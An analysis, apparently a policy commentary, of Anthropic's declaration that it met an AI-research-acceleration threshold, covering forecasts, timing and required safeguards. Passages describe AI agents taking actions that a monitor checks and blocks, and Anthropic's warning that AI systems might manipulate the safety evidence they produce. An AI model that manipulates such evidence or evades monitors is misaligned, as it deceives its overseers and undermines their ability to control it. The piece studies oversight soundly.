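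| Document | What Anthropic judged | Conclusion | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| First amended prospectus, 2 November | The company's progress | "may imminently meet" the threshold | Future models |
| Mythos 5.2 system card, 9 November | One model | Not met, but uncertain | Model not close to replacing research staff |
| Second amended prospectus, 10 November | The company's progress | Met | Expected future models and overall rate of progress |

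Both November conclusions can be correct because one concerns whether a single model could replace the research staff, and the other concerns the rate of progress across a series of models over time. Anthropic only has to expect that rate to double.

Suppose Anthropic's baseline is 13 points a year on a capability index, and its models up to Mythos 5.2 have recently gained 24 points a year, an acceleration factor of about 1.85. Suppose also that forecasts for the next models imply 28 points a year, a factor of about 2.15. Anthropic could then accurately write in the card that its current model had not met the threshold, and in the prospectus that the company had met it.

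This leaves some doubt about whether the policy's duties for a "highly capable" model apply, because Anthropic has not said that it has one. Its promise to delay development in some circumstances also covers a model it is about to have, so that promise could apply even if Anthropic only expects to cross the threshold soon. Anthropic could remove the doubt by naming the model or models it has in mind.

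It would also help to know how strong the forecast is, but as Zinner points out, the prospectus doesn't specify how much acceleration Anthropic expects or when. METR saw forecasts of future models' results but couldn't describe them because Anthropic redacted them. Outsiders can sometimes test a claim about a current model, but to check a forecast they have to wait for the outcome and have a record of what was predicted. Anthropic could give METR a dated copy of its forecasts to publish once the models are out.

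### How late the determination came

If Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, it took 118 days to say so. At twice the baseline rate, that is enough time for progress that would ordinarily take nearly eight months. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training its unreleased Model 3 in August or September and Model 4 in September or October, both within that period.

The delay was shorter if the majority view is right and the crossing came after 15 July. The declaration might even have preceded the crossing, since Anthropic based it on models still to come. METR's measured speed-up of about 1.9 up to October doesn't settle the timing, because its margin of error includes values well above and well below two.

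The rule's wording makes Anthropic look later, because the threshold is met once the company expects a doubling. By August it had good reason to expect one. Its central estimate was just under two, AI was taking over more of the research, and the company thought it might already have crossed the threshold. Co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote, in the statement reproduced by ETV Bharat, that Anthropic had started the process with METR earlier in the year because it anticipated further acceleration. If Anthropic had declared the threshold met in the August report, it would have done so 88 days earlier than it did in the prospectus.

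In Anthropic's defence, the policy sets no time limit on "expect". If the acceleration factor doubles every year, a company that looks six months ahead expects to reach a factor of two once the present factor is about 1.4, and a company that looks a year ahead expects to reach it before any acceleration has occurred. Without a limit, anyone who believes that AI will eventually double the pace of research could declare the threshold met immediately. Anthropic also had reason to be cautious in August because it suspected that its estimate was too high.

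A six-month horizon would have been sensible, since the safeguards take time to build. With that horizon and the same yearly doubling, both the August estimate and the "1.5 or more" in the September card would have been enough.

### What comparing successive models would have caught

An assessor who compared each model with the previous one would probably have become concerned sooner. Mythos was several months ahead of the trend on Anthropic's capability index, so comparing it with the preceding Opus model in the spring would have given the assessor good reason to investigate. But Opus 4.7 then scored close to the old trend, and the assessor might well have become less concerned.

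The same method would have been little use in July, when METR thinks Anthropic may have crossed the threshold. Sonnet 5 was weaker than Mythos 5 in AI research and Opus 5 was about equal to it, so neither release looked like a step forward. The faster models were internal, so a comparison limited to public releases would have missed them.

Comparing the internal models would have worked better, but only if the assessor also recorded their dates. Suppose each new model gains four points over the last. If the company goes from finishing a model every three months to finishing one every six weeks, its yearly gain rises from 16 points to about 35, but each comparison with the previous model still shows four points. At Anthropic, the intervals between Models 2, 3 and 4 may have mattered as much as the size of each gain.

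Test scores would also not reflect a fall in price, which lets a company run more research agents for the same money. Observer describes Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 as two variants of one underlying model that Anthropic promotes for its cost and speed.

### What the crossing requires

Once the threshold is met, the policy calls for the security projects, central logs, behaviour studies and outside review already described, but it does not oblige Anthropic to stop or slow down. Anthropic will search the logs for security threats, for worrying behaviour by people or AI systems, and for training data that conflicts with the public document setting out Claude's intended values. Its own testers must become better at getting past its safeguards than all the participants in its bug-bounty programmes combined.

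Anthropic lists these measures without dates. Rodriguez interprets the plan as steps to take by the time the company reaches the threshold, which is the more protective reading. This reading also makes a late determination more serious, because the company can't complete research into new forms of security in the week of an announcement.

Some of the monitoring existed before November. Business Today reports that about 30,000 agents were working at once on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August and a monitoring system checked their actions before they took effect. Of more than a billion decisions by research and engineering agents that month, the system blocked about one in 47,000, or a little over 21,000. A second system reviewed transcripts afterwards, and Anthropic's staff received about 50 high-priority cases a week.

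This is a substantial start, but the full plan also covers people, and it applies to all critical work rather than one platform. The low blocking rate is also hard to interpret. It could mean that the agents rarely tried anything harmful or that the monitor missed much of what they did. Anthropic could tell which by planting known violations and publishing the share that the monitor catches.

The policy contains a more demanding list for the whole industry. At this threshold, it recommends that a leading developer make a strong argument that

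- even well-resourced attackers, including states, could not gain much dangerous help by misusing or stealing its models,
- malicious insiders, up to and including the chief executive, could not use the models to cause catastrophe, and
- the models are unlikely to cause one on their own.

For the last of these, Anthropic warns that AI systems might by then have produced much of the safety evidence, and might have manipulated it. It would not commit to following this list unilaterally. It argues that if one developer paused, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. That is a reason not to halt unilaterally, but a weaker reason not to control what insiders can do, because such controls reduce a company's lead far less. By its own account, Anthropic has now reached a point where safety requires more than it has promised to do.

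### After the filing

In the prospectus, Anthropic said that it was still assessing the data and implications of meeting the threshold, and would publish further reports. Two days later, Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. Investors were therefore formally told that the threshold had been met before many readers of Anthropic's safety publications could have known. On 5 November, McCandlish had promised to publish, within weeks, an analysis of Anthropic's pace and its position under the policy, along with new security and safety measures.

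Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called in September for the industry to improve AI more slowly. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed legislation that would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He wrote that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, outside assessors with access similar to employees', and had taken first steps towards following his proposals voluntarily. He still considered a halt to AI development neither feasible nor desirable. The amended prospectus was consistent with his position. UA.News reports that Anthropic did not currently expect to be able to let Claude design and build its next frontier models safely without meaningful human oversight.

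Critics doubt that Anthropic will slow down on its own. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the October filing as a business plan built around recursive self-improvement, with a warning that Anthropic would lose to its rivals without it. On his reading, the company would slow down only as part of an industry-wide effort. If he is right, meeting the threshold in Anthropic's safety policy is both a warning sign and evidence that its business plan is working. That gives the company a commercial reason to announce that it has met the threshold, and another to avoid any safeguard that would slow its research.

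Brinsa makes a separate complaint that the public received METR's verdict without most of the material behind it. The same is true of Anthropic's forecast. Mowshowitz wants Congress to subpoena the full METR report. A confidential review by officials with qualified technical staff would partly answer the complaint. It would also be consistent with McCandlish's reason for the redactions, because officials could test the forecast without giving competitors the methods.
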